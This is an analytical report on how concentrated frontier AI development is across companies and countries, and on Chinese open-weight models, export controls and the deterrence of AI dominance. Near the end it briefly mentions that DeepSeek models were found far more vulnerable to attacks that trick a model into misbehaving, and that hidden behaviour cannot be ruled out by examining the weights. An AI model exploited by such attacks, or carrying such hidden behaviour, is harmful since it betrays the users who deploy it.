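The same calculation for the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI charts gives an effective number of about 10. This differs from the country result because a country total counts OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as one. Taken separately, the eight American organisations on the chart have an effective number of about 4.5, and the ten from mainland China about 5.8.

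Which result matters depends on whether governments can direct the companies on their territory. If they can, the ten developers amount to two or three players. If the companies decide for themselves, ten is the closer estimate, provided that counting releases is a fair way to measure what each company can do.

### Compute and revenue by company

Counting releases makes advanced AI look less concentrated than it is. It gives the University of Illinois, with three models, the same weight as Meta, and counts a small specialised model the same as a flagship that was very expensive to train. Epoch AI, which compiles the list, also includes some models for their citations or historical significance, and these are not necessarily powerful.

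Compute is a better guide to who can build the next frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX) 0.62 million. The effective number of companies is 4.5, close to the maximum of five, so compute is divided fairly evenly among them. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

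Epoch AI has not yet made such estimates for Chinese developers. But according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies of all kinds owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. Even if Chinese developers had used all of those chips and split them among many small teams, the effective number would be only about 6. Chips rented abroad would raise it slightly.

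Revenue is even more concentrated. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports the research firm Rhodium Group's mid-2026 estimates of the leading developers' annualised revenue, which is the latest monthly figure multiplied by 12. The estimates are $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1 billion for Moonshot, $0.8 billion for MiniMax and $0.5 billion for DeepSeek. Z.ai told investors that it had reached $1.8 billion. The effective number of companies among these eight is 2.3.

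The true figure is probably higher, because the list leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The two leaders also record sales made through cloud companies differently, with Anthropic counting the full price the customer pays and OpenAI only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). This hardly affects the result, because the effective number would be 2.4 even if the two companies had equal revenue. You and Bye also cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which would give OpenAI and Anthropic about half of it.

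| What is counted | Players in the data | Effective number | Source | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models by country, 2025 | 7 | 2.3 | Stanford HAI | Countries with no notable model |
| Notable models by organisation, 2025 | 20 | 10 | Stanford HAI | Differences in size and quality |
| Compute used, December 2025 | 5 | 4.5 | Epoch AI | Chinese developers |
| Annualised revenue, mid-2026 | 8 | 2.3 | Exame | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI |

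These numbers are all approximate, but the measures most relevant to who can pay for the next frontier model point to between two and six companies.

### What developers no longer disclose

Concentration is hard to measure partly because the leading companies have become more secretive. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, 80 came without training code and four with fully open-source code, Stanford HAI found. Developers sold access to 45 of that year's 95 notable models through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs use the model.

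Companies also withhold basic facts about their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most expensive systems. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its total computing capacity over several years, and it reported that capacity in units of electrical power.

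The secrecy protects the leaders because rivals can't copy methods they haven't seen. It also makes it harder for independent researchers to reproduce results, audit development or check safety claims. Financial law has recently forced more disclosure than scientific custom did. Anthropic had to publish a 335-page prospectus before it could sell shares to the public, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* calls the document the clearest view yet of how such companies pay for their models.

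### A few rich companies and a changing crowd

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in the United States as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, and many started out in other businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project. Xiaomi, a maker of consumer products, released its first MiMo model in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it claims to have trained entirely on Chinese chips.

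Gul sees this spread as a national strength, because China stays near the frontier even if one or two companies fail. "Dozens" probably overstates the number of competitors, though. Since the "hundred-model war" of 2023, the independent start-ups have dwindled to a handful, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to Global Neighbours. Use within China is concentrated too. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (张), a Chinese account of an Epoch AI study, reports that ByteDance's cloud business handled 49.5% of the traffic to language models on China's public clouds in 2025. Companies from other industries keep joining the list of Chinese developers, but a few large companies handle most of the use.

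The American and Chinese AI industries differ more in money than in number of companies. Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, and puts American data-centre investment at about $800 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, while OpenAI raised $122 billion in March alone.

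Chinese AI developers earn much less than their American rivals, which makes it hard for them to invest as much. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about that much from AI in a year. China's larger companies can subsidise their models from other businesses, but their finances are under strain. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

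The start-ups depend on patient investors. In August investors valued Moonshot at 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. Logan Wright, a partner at Rhodium Group, told CNBC that Chinese laboratories would rely heavily on a favourable stock market, which has historically been a poor bet in China.

### The cloud companies behind the developers

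Developers that look independent often rent their chips from competitors. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

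Anthropic's prospectus shows unusually clearly how the company is tied to its competitors. Amazon and Google have invested in it. Together with Microsoft, they also sell it compute, resell its Claude models and compete with it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes these three at least $269 billion for compute. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026) puts the total for all named contracts, including one with Anthropic's competitor SpaceXAI, at roughly $637 billion.

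A supplier in that position could put pressure on a developer by raising prices, delaying capacity or favouring its own models. But Anthropic buys from several suppliers that compete for its business, and a cloud company that cut it off would lose one of the industry's largest customers. The dependence is probably strongest when chips are scarce, because no other supplier could then take over quickly. Google's position deserves particular attention because it is a leading developer, owns the most chips, and both invests in and supplies one of its two main rivals.

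Control within Anthropic is also concentrated. The seven co-founders will keep 50.1% of the shareholder vote through a single special share, while the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. This limits what Amazon, Google or Wall Street can demand of the company, but it leaves the founders and the trust in charge of a business whose revenue reached roughly $17 billion in the third quarter, according to CNBC figures in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*.

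### What governments can make companies do

The Chinese state has put more money into hardware than into models. State funds and related bodies supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, 凤凰网 reports. They supplied 47% of the investment in chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14%. Wright thinks the government is unlikely to fund the frontier laboratories directly, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*.

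Other support reaches the developers indirectly. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, vouchers for subsidised compute, and state-backed laboratories. RAND judges that private technology firms still drove most of the industry's growth, and that officials wasted some of the support, for instance by allocating chips poorly. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes funding arriving faster than the industry can absorb it, and compares this with the state's earlier support for solar panels and electric vehicles. Such support may help explain why so many developers survive on small revenues.

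The state is also a customer, though it accounts for a shrinking share of some companies' revenue. In 2025 Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue from systems it installed on clients' own premises, and those clients included government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. By the first half of 2026 that share had fallen to 13.5%, because Z.ai had moved towards selling standard access over the internet. Financial dependence is therefore a weak measure of Beijing's influence over the model developers. Beijing has more influence through its legal powers. For example, officials restricted the travel of the founders of Manus.

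The US government influences AI companies more by restricting sales and access than by funding them. Private investors finance the American developers, but export rules determine where chip and cloud companies may sell. The government has also limited access to at least one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to selected customers, according to Forkast.

On this evidence, neither government runs its model developers day to day, so counting the companies separately still makes sense in ordinary times. In a crisis, counting countries could become more realistic, because both governments already decide who may buy what, and China also decides who may leave the country.

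### Has Chinese competition weakened the American companies?

A company has market power if it can charge well above its costs without losing its customers. Chinese developers challenge that power mainly by charging less. Forkast reports that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. The gap can be far larger for the cheaper Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), while GPT-5.5 costs $5.00.

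Customers have responded by using more Chinese models, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one interface. Chinese models' share of business tokens there rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to a weekly peak of 46% by mid-2026. American businesses are among the users, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* describes start-ups that have spent months building code and prompts around particular Chinese models. Switching to other models would now require an engineering project.

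Anthropic handled 14.8% of OpenRouter's tokens but took more than half of the money spent there, according to Exame. Its customers therefore paid on average nearly six times as much per token as other companies' customers. Many customers send routine tasks to the cheapest capable model and keep hard ones for American models, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI*. They evidently think the better model is worth the higher price, so the price difference reflects quality as well as market power.

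OpenRouter is also a small and unrepresentative part of the market. Its users chose a service built for comparing prices, whereas most people use an AI company's own application. The venture-capital firm Wing VC emphasizes the Chinese gains in *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, but it acknowledges that such applications get far more traffic than OpenRouter.

The companies' accounts show little sign of lost customers. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and the number paying at least $100,000 a year had risen from about 950 to 11,900. Rhodium Group estimates that Anthropic keeps about 65% of its revenue after the direct costs of its service, compared with 45% at DeepSeek and 26% at Z.ai. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* also shows little sign of lost customers, though it compares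 only start-ups.

Chinese competition has probably limited what anyone can charge for routine work, but it has not visibly weakened the top American developers' hold on the customers who pay most. That hold depends on having better models, so it could weaken quickly if Chinese developers' lag shrank or if buyers decided that slightly older capabilities were good enough.

Open weights limit the Chinese developers' own market power. On 26 August Z.ai offered GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and released the weights the same day. Twelve other companies were selling the model a day later, and 26 by mid-September, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. Z.ai's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. 张 also cites an estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

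The developers are trying to recover some of that money. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue. Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its cloud service in October and will share the proceeds with its developer, Z.ai. When an Amazon customer replaces Claude with GLM-5.3, Anthropic loses a sale, but Amazon still receives a share of the payment.

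## Do open Chinese models spread power, or only access?

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, so Amazon customers who pay for the model could also download it and run it themselves. The argument that open models distribute power relies on such releases to bring strong AI to countries and organisations that could not train it. Chinese open models have spread widely, and many users no longer have to buy from a few American companies. The ability to build the next model has spread much less. Beijing has also begun to write rules for what Chinese developers may send abroad.

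### How many people use Chinese open models

Most adoption figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish and download open models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site (existing models trained further for a particular use) were based on Chinese ones.

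The download shares come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), who analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. They counted each user at most once a day, and they counted only models less than a year old because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. Over the whole period since 2020, American developers have had 27.5% of downloads and Chinese developers 6.3%, so the Chinese lead is recent.

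Both countries' shares look small because 57.6% of recent downloads were credited to unaffiliated users and to international or online groups. Some of the largest groups repackage other developers' models to run on cheaper machines. Downloads of a repackaged Qwen model are credited to the group rather than Alibaba, so the published shares probably understate the use of both Chinese and American models.

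The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table that gives China 44.2% of downloads in 2025 and the United States 27.9%. The table apparently comes from the same project's public dashboard. Longpre and colleagues warn that the dashboard uses less precise data and, unlike the paper, does not remove repeat downloads. China has 8% more downloads than the United States in the stricter count and 58% more in the looser one, so the fact that China leads is safer to quote than the size of its lead.

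The 63% figure also needs care, because the chart behind it apparently includes only models fine-tuned from American, European or Chinese originals. It measures uploads rather than use, so a student's experiment counts as much as a model with a million users. The data come from the ATOM Project, whose *The ATOM Report* (2026) relies mainly on public download counts and on records of which model each derivative started from.

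Newer evidence still shows wide adoption. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models by March 2026, the largest such family on Hugging Face. In September, *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warned that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

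National projects also use Chinese models. In March the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then Japan's largest model, with money from a government programme. Its configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen.

### Do 80% of American start-ups use them?

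Commentators often say that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese open models. The figure seems to come from a 2025 remark by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm a16z, about start-ups that came to the firm with products built on open models. The firm wrote in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones.

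The a16z figure excludes start-ups that build only on closed models. If, hypothetically, a quarter of start-ups built on open models and 80% of those used Chinese ones, only 20% of all start-ups would be using Chinese open models. Many of those would also use American models. The start-ups that seek money from a16z are not a random sample, and the firm quotes the figure in an article that argues for American leadership in open-source AI.

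Start-ups have good reasons to choose Chinese models. Eugene Cheah runs Featherless, a San Francisco company that offers access to some 30,000 models. In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), he compares Chinese models to a Honda that works at scale and frontier models to a Ferrari. He says many of the groups he knows are content to stay one generation behind.

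### What a release transfers

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who runs the model and how they use it. How much recipients gain depends on their other resources.

| What a user may want | Does a weight release supply it? |
|---|---|
| A working model outside the developer's control | Yes, if the user has the chips |
| A version adapted to local languages or tasks | Yes, within the licence |
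| A model to test and examine | Yes, though weights seldom explain why a model behaves as it does |
| A copy that the developer cannot withdraw | Yes |
| The training data | Seldom |
| The training code | Seldom |
| Chips | No |
| The next version | Only if the developer releases that too |

Licences for open Chinese models have become less restrictive. In 2024 Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. By the end of April 2025 both companies had released stronger models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, under standard licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute them. Moonshot has kept more conditions on its Kimi models.

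The share of downloads going to models whose makers had disclosed publicly available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, Longpre and colleagues found. Without the data, outsiders cannot rebuild a model, check what it learned from or correct faults in the data itself. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, sees Chinese developers as quite open with weights and somewhat less open with source code, according to UDN.

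Few users can run the largest models. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small number of well-equipped users download very large models, and most people download small ones. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than 1,600 times the 2025 median.

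### What it would cost a university to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model when it came out. If each parameter is stored in half a byte, a common way to shrink a model with some loss of quality, the file is 1.4 terabytes. A university with a connection of one gigabit per second could download it in about three hours.

To run the model at a useful speed, the university needs enough chip memory to hold the whole file. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes, so the university needs two. Suppose each server costs $350,000 and lasts four years, electricity and cooling for both cost $35,000 a year, and two engineers cost $100,000 a year each. The total is $410,000 a year, including $175,000 for hardware. For 20,000 students and staff, that is about $20 per person, provided no more than a few hundred use the model at once.

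These are rough assumptions, but a rich university could pay twice as much. A small state serving a million people on the same terms would need 100 servers, or about $35 million of hardware, which most governments could afford.

Making such a model is much harder. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier and smaller Moonshot model, took about 4.2 × 10^24 calculations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. If each of the university's 16 chips sustained 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, repeating that training run would take about 21 years. The university would also need the data, the code and the results of all the earlier experiments.

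Chips can be hard to get even for a buyer with money. Under the American rule of November 2026, a supplier would probably need a licence to ship these servers to a Malaysian university, though the university could download the model without asking anyone. It could rent chips or pay a company to host the model. It would then depend on that provider, though it could switch to another and keep using the same model.

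### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before any of these models existed. He separated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each has different effects. He expected more openness to have mostly good short-term effects, since useful technology reaches more people sooner.

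Bostrom's view of the longer term was more mixed. If developers share code and science, they are likely to be closer together when advanced AI arrives. This makes it less likely that one of them gains a monopoly, which supports the distribution argument. It also makes the leader more likely to lose its lead if it slows down for safety. He thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long term.

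Chinese releases only partly fit this scheme. Developers publish science in the technical reports released with their models, and USCC credits them with advances in design and training that are now standard at other companies. The weights are closer to a finished product. A hospital or a software company can use them immediately, but a rival developer learns less from them about how to build something better. The reports therefore probably contribute more than the weights to the narrowing of the race that Bostrom expected.

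Open weights help developers who build on them. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, some built on Meta's Llama. Chinese laboratories had begun by building on Llama, so open American models helped create the companies that now lead in open models.

### Why Chinese companies release their models

Open release suits companies that are trying to catch up. Chinese developers cannot easily persuade foreign customers to send data to an unfamiliar firm's servers, but customers take less risk if they can run the model on their own computers. Outside developers also improve the model and adapt it to more kinds of hardware. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, says in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that the company benefits from "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself".

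Companies that release open models expect to earn money indirectly. Alibaba hopes Qwen users will also rent its cloud servers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with other companies' data centres or install systems for clients. Open releases also earn researchers a reputation abroad. Once several strong models are free, other companies struggle to charge for closed ones. Baidu's chief executive had been among China's loudest defenders of closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

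China's government has encouraged openness since its 2017 AI plan, mostly through favourable conditions and seldom by paying developers directly. DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no state money. Openness also helps China's diplomacy, because officials can contrast China with the United States, which restricts chip exports and keeps its best models closed. When Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July, he warned that unequal access to AI could cause "new historical injustices", according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*.

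Several of these motives would weaken if a Chinese company took the lead. The company would need less outside help and have more to lose by giving its work away, and Xi's government would have a more valuable technology to protect.

### Signs of restriction in 2026

Alibaba was the first large developer to pull back from open releases, and by April 2026 it had kept its most capable model closed for the first time. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs, which suggested that Alibaba had made the decision itself rather than followed an official order, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Reuters then reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

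The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in July Xi told the Shanghai conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". But the planning ministry linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

The ministry's proposal came on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that China bans or restricts for export. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters would need a licence to transfer the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests:

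- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

Kimi K3 meets the second test. The third test would cover a smaller model that performed very well, and it would keep applying to China's best models as frontier models improved.

The draft leaves considerable room for open releases. It exempts technology in the public domain, including models already released. According to ITHome, the ministry promises an automatic licence for new releases of restricted models, issued more or less on filing. The ministry also promises extra export help for joint projects among members of WAICO, China's new AI organisation.

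Foreign customers who use a restricted model over the internet would face no control, but a Chinese company would need a licence to install the same model on a customer's servers abroad. If the automatic licences for open releases became harder to get, the rules would push foreigners towards services that the developer controls.

One part of the new system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before licensing the listed technologies abroad, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says this requirement covers model weights. Within a week, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The comment period on the proposed controls ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded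 Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their latest models. The draft rules, which would ban the export of some AI hacking tools, may have contributed. But Alibaba had closed an earlier flagship months before the draft, and its large cloud business gives it another reason to sell access. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it could stop them.

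### Freedom from one supplier, dependence on another

A company that sells a closed model can cut off customers at any time, as Anthropic does in China, and its government can order it to. Nobody can cut off users who have downloaded the weights and own the machines to run them, and these users also keep their data. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, wherever the model came from.

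Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI could download DeepSeek V4 Pro and find that it lagged much further behind leading models than the tests DeepSeek chose had suggested. A researcher in Nairobi could check a smaller model in the same way, without an agreement with the company.

Users of open Chinese models still depend on Chinese laboratories for new ones. Transpacifica estimates that these laboratories provide practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. On a ranking by user votes in December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories stood above OpenAI's best open model, and only one other non-Chinese model, from the French company Mistral, made the top 25. Users can easily replace any one Chinese supplier, since more than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong models. But all of these organisations answer to the Chinese government,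 which could affect every one of them with a single decision.

The US government could also interrupt the supply of Chinese models. GZERO Media reports that the White House has considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which would stop American companies from dealing with them without a licence. Copies already downloaded would still work, though companies might hesitate to build on them.

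Open Chinese models also carry political influence. Chinese developers must have their models vetted for agreement with socialist values before release, according to The Decoder's 2024 article *China's AI models soar with help from US open-source technology*. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, found that leading Chinese systems repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60% of the time, as The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports. Users who have the weights can remove some of this influence by retraining the model. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek R1 in 2025 to answer questions that the original avoided. But most users never retrain a model, and a slant is harder to correct when nobody has noticed it.

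Security flaws raise a similar problem. The Decoder also reports a CAISI finding that DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more vulnerable than comparable American ones to attacks that trick a model into misbehaving. A careful user can add filters, but a small office that installs the model unmodified will inherit the weakness. Users also cannot rule out hidden behaviour by examining the weights, because nobody can yet predict from them everything a large model will do.

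Suppose that open models trail the frontier by six months and that all Chinese developers stopped releasing them tomorrow. A year later, the university would still be using Kimi K3, by then about 18 months behind the frontier, unless American, French or other developers had released a newer open model. Kimi K3 would translate, write programs and answer students' questions as well as it does today, but it would be much less useful for defending the university's network against an attacker with a newer model.

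## Would several strong AI countries stop one from dominating the others?

A country with outdated AI would be vulnerable to attack. The argument for distributing AI across countries depends on rivals with similar models restraining each other. A country whose AI roughly matches its rival's can retaliate against an attack as well as defend against it, and it can sell or give AI to third countries, which then have less reason to obey the leading country. This doesn't require exact equality. The Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States during the Cold War, but it had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

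The main objection is that a small lead in AI could grow into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its owner dominate the world. Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, so the answer depends largely on how much a lead of a few months could grow.

### How much a few months could matter

One way to measure a model's ability is by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need for them. If this length doubles every four months, a follower four months behind the leader can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. For a follower seven months behind, the leader's tasks are 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as long.

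Now suppose AI takes over much of AI research and makes development three times as fast, so that task length doubles every 1.33 months. If the lags stay the same in months, a four-month lag covers three doublings, or a factor of 8, and a seven-month lag covers 5.25 doublings, or a factor of about 38.

| Lag at the start | Factor before the speed-up | Factor if the lag in months stays fixed | Factor if both speed up on the same date |
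|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 38 | 3.4 |

If the lag is fixed, the follower repeats the leader's path, including the speed-up, four or seven months later. With a four-month lag, the follower gains one doubling in the four months before its own speed-up while the leader gains three, so the gap grows from one doubling to three. After that, both move at the faster pace, and the leader stays ahead by a factor of 8.

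If the follower speeds up on the same date as the leader, the factor between them doesn't grow, and the lags shrink to about 1.3 and 2.3 months. If it never speeds up, it falls another half a doubling behind every month, which turns a four-month lag into a factor of 128 within a year. The date of the follower's speed-up therefore matters more than the size of today's lag. Chips also matter because AI researchers run on them, so a country with a fifth of the leader's compute could speed up less even if it started on the same date.

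The ratio of task lengths doesn't measure the ratio of power between countries. Suppose the leader's AI can handle tasks that would take a skilled person eight days, and the follower's can handle tasks of one day. If breaking into a well-defended network takes three days, only the leader can do it, which is a bigger difference than a factor of 8 suggests. If it takes half a day, both can do it, and the leader's longer task length matters little. The follower may also be able to split a long job into short ones and have people check each part. Military power also depends on factories, drones, soldiers and nuclear weapons, which don't increase in proportion to the length of tasks a country's AI can handle.

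### Could a lead in AI defeat nuclear weapons?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes what it would take for superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to increase very quickly, since a gradual increase would let rivals build their own systems or see the result coming and intervene. The new capability would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because nobody can safely dominate a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities.

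They take both conditions from people who want the United States to race, and do not argue that either will hold. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI might meet the second condition by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or by making a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also report a counterargument from the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

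In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country's AI would advance fast enough to let it dominate the others. They point out that between 2022 and 2025 American AI improved at a manageable pace and China stayed about six months behind. They add that China could probably steal a leading model if it wanted to, and that nuclear powers could harden their forces against AI-enabled attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that past lags are a poor guide to what happens once AI does all the research, because the first country to reach that stage, which they call an intelligence recursion, could pull away.

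The lag calculation supports their reply if the follower starts its own recursion late, but theft could let it start sooner. Successful theft would also make the race pointless for the leader, and even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman argue that this creates a dilemma for the United States. If China can steal the results of an American project, the project gives no lasting lead, and if China can't, it has a strong reason to attack the project before completion.

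The balance is also weak because neither side can measure it accurately. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but not AI ability. Even for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone could download, estimates of its lag behind the leading models ranged from two to eight months. Estimates of a secret military system would be far less reliable. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could go to war because each believed it would win, and that fear of a disabling first strike could make a government quick to shoot in a crisis even if no such strike were possible. Two strong AI countries may therefore be able to deter each other and still misjudge when to use force.

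### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country could also dominate the others without attacking anyone, by what Hadshar calls outgrowing the world. Tom Davidson examines how likely this is in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. He expects growth to become faster than exponential once AI and robots can do most work, because a country could then invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest.

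He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is the same for every country. A larger economy accelerates sooner. A country that starts 25% bigger than another is 50% bigger once its own output has doubled, three times as big once its output has grown eightfold, and eleven times as big once it has grown fortyfold.

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other three quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and he considers it plausible that one could reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States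 to about 70%. A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, so he presumably means the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a 73% share. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. To stop this, the leader would have to block sales of chips, robots and AI services that foreigners could take apart or learn from. Its own companies would resist, since they would be competing to sell them. No country has most of the world's workers and factories, either. In Davidson's example, American AI systems teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, and the robots then belong to Germany's industry.

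A comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes how much would leak, arguing that once AI systems do the research, no human employee knows the secrets and no human spy can join the team. The commenter thinks a head start of years, and perhaps of months, would be enough even for a small country, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. A small country would find that hard to ensure. The point about leaks is stronger for research than for products, because buyers can examine a product even if its design was secret.

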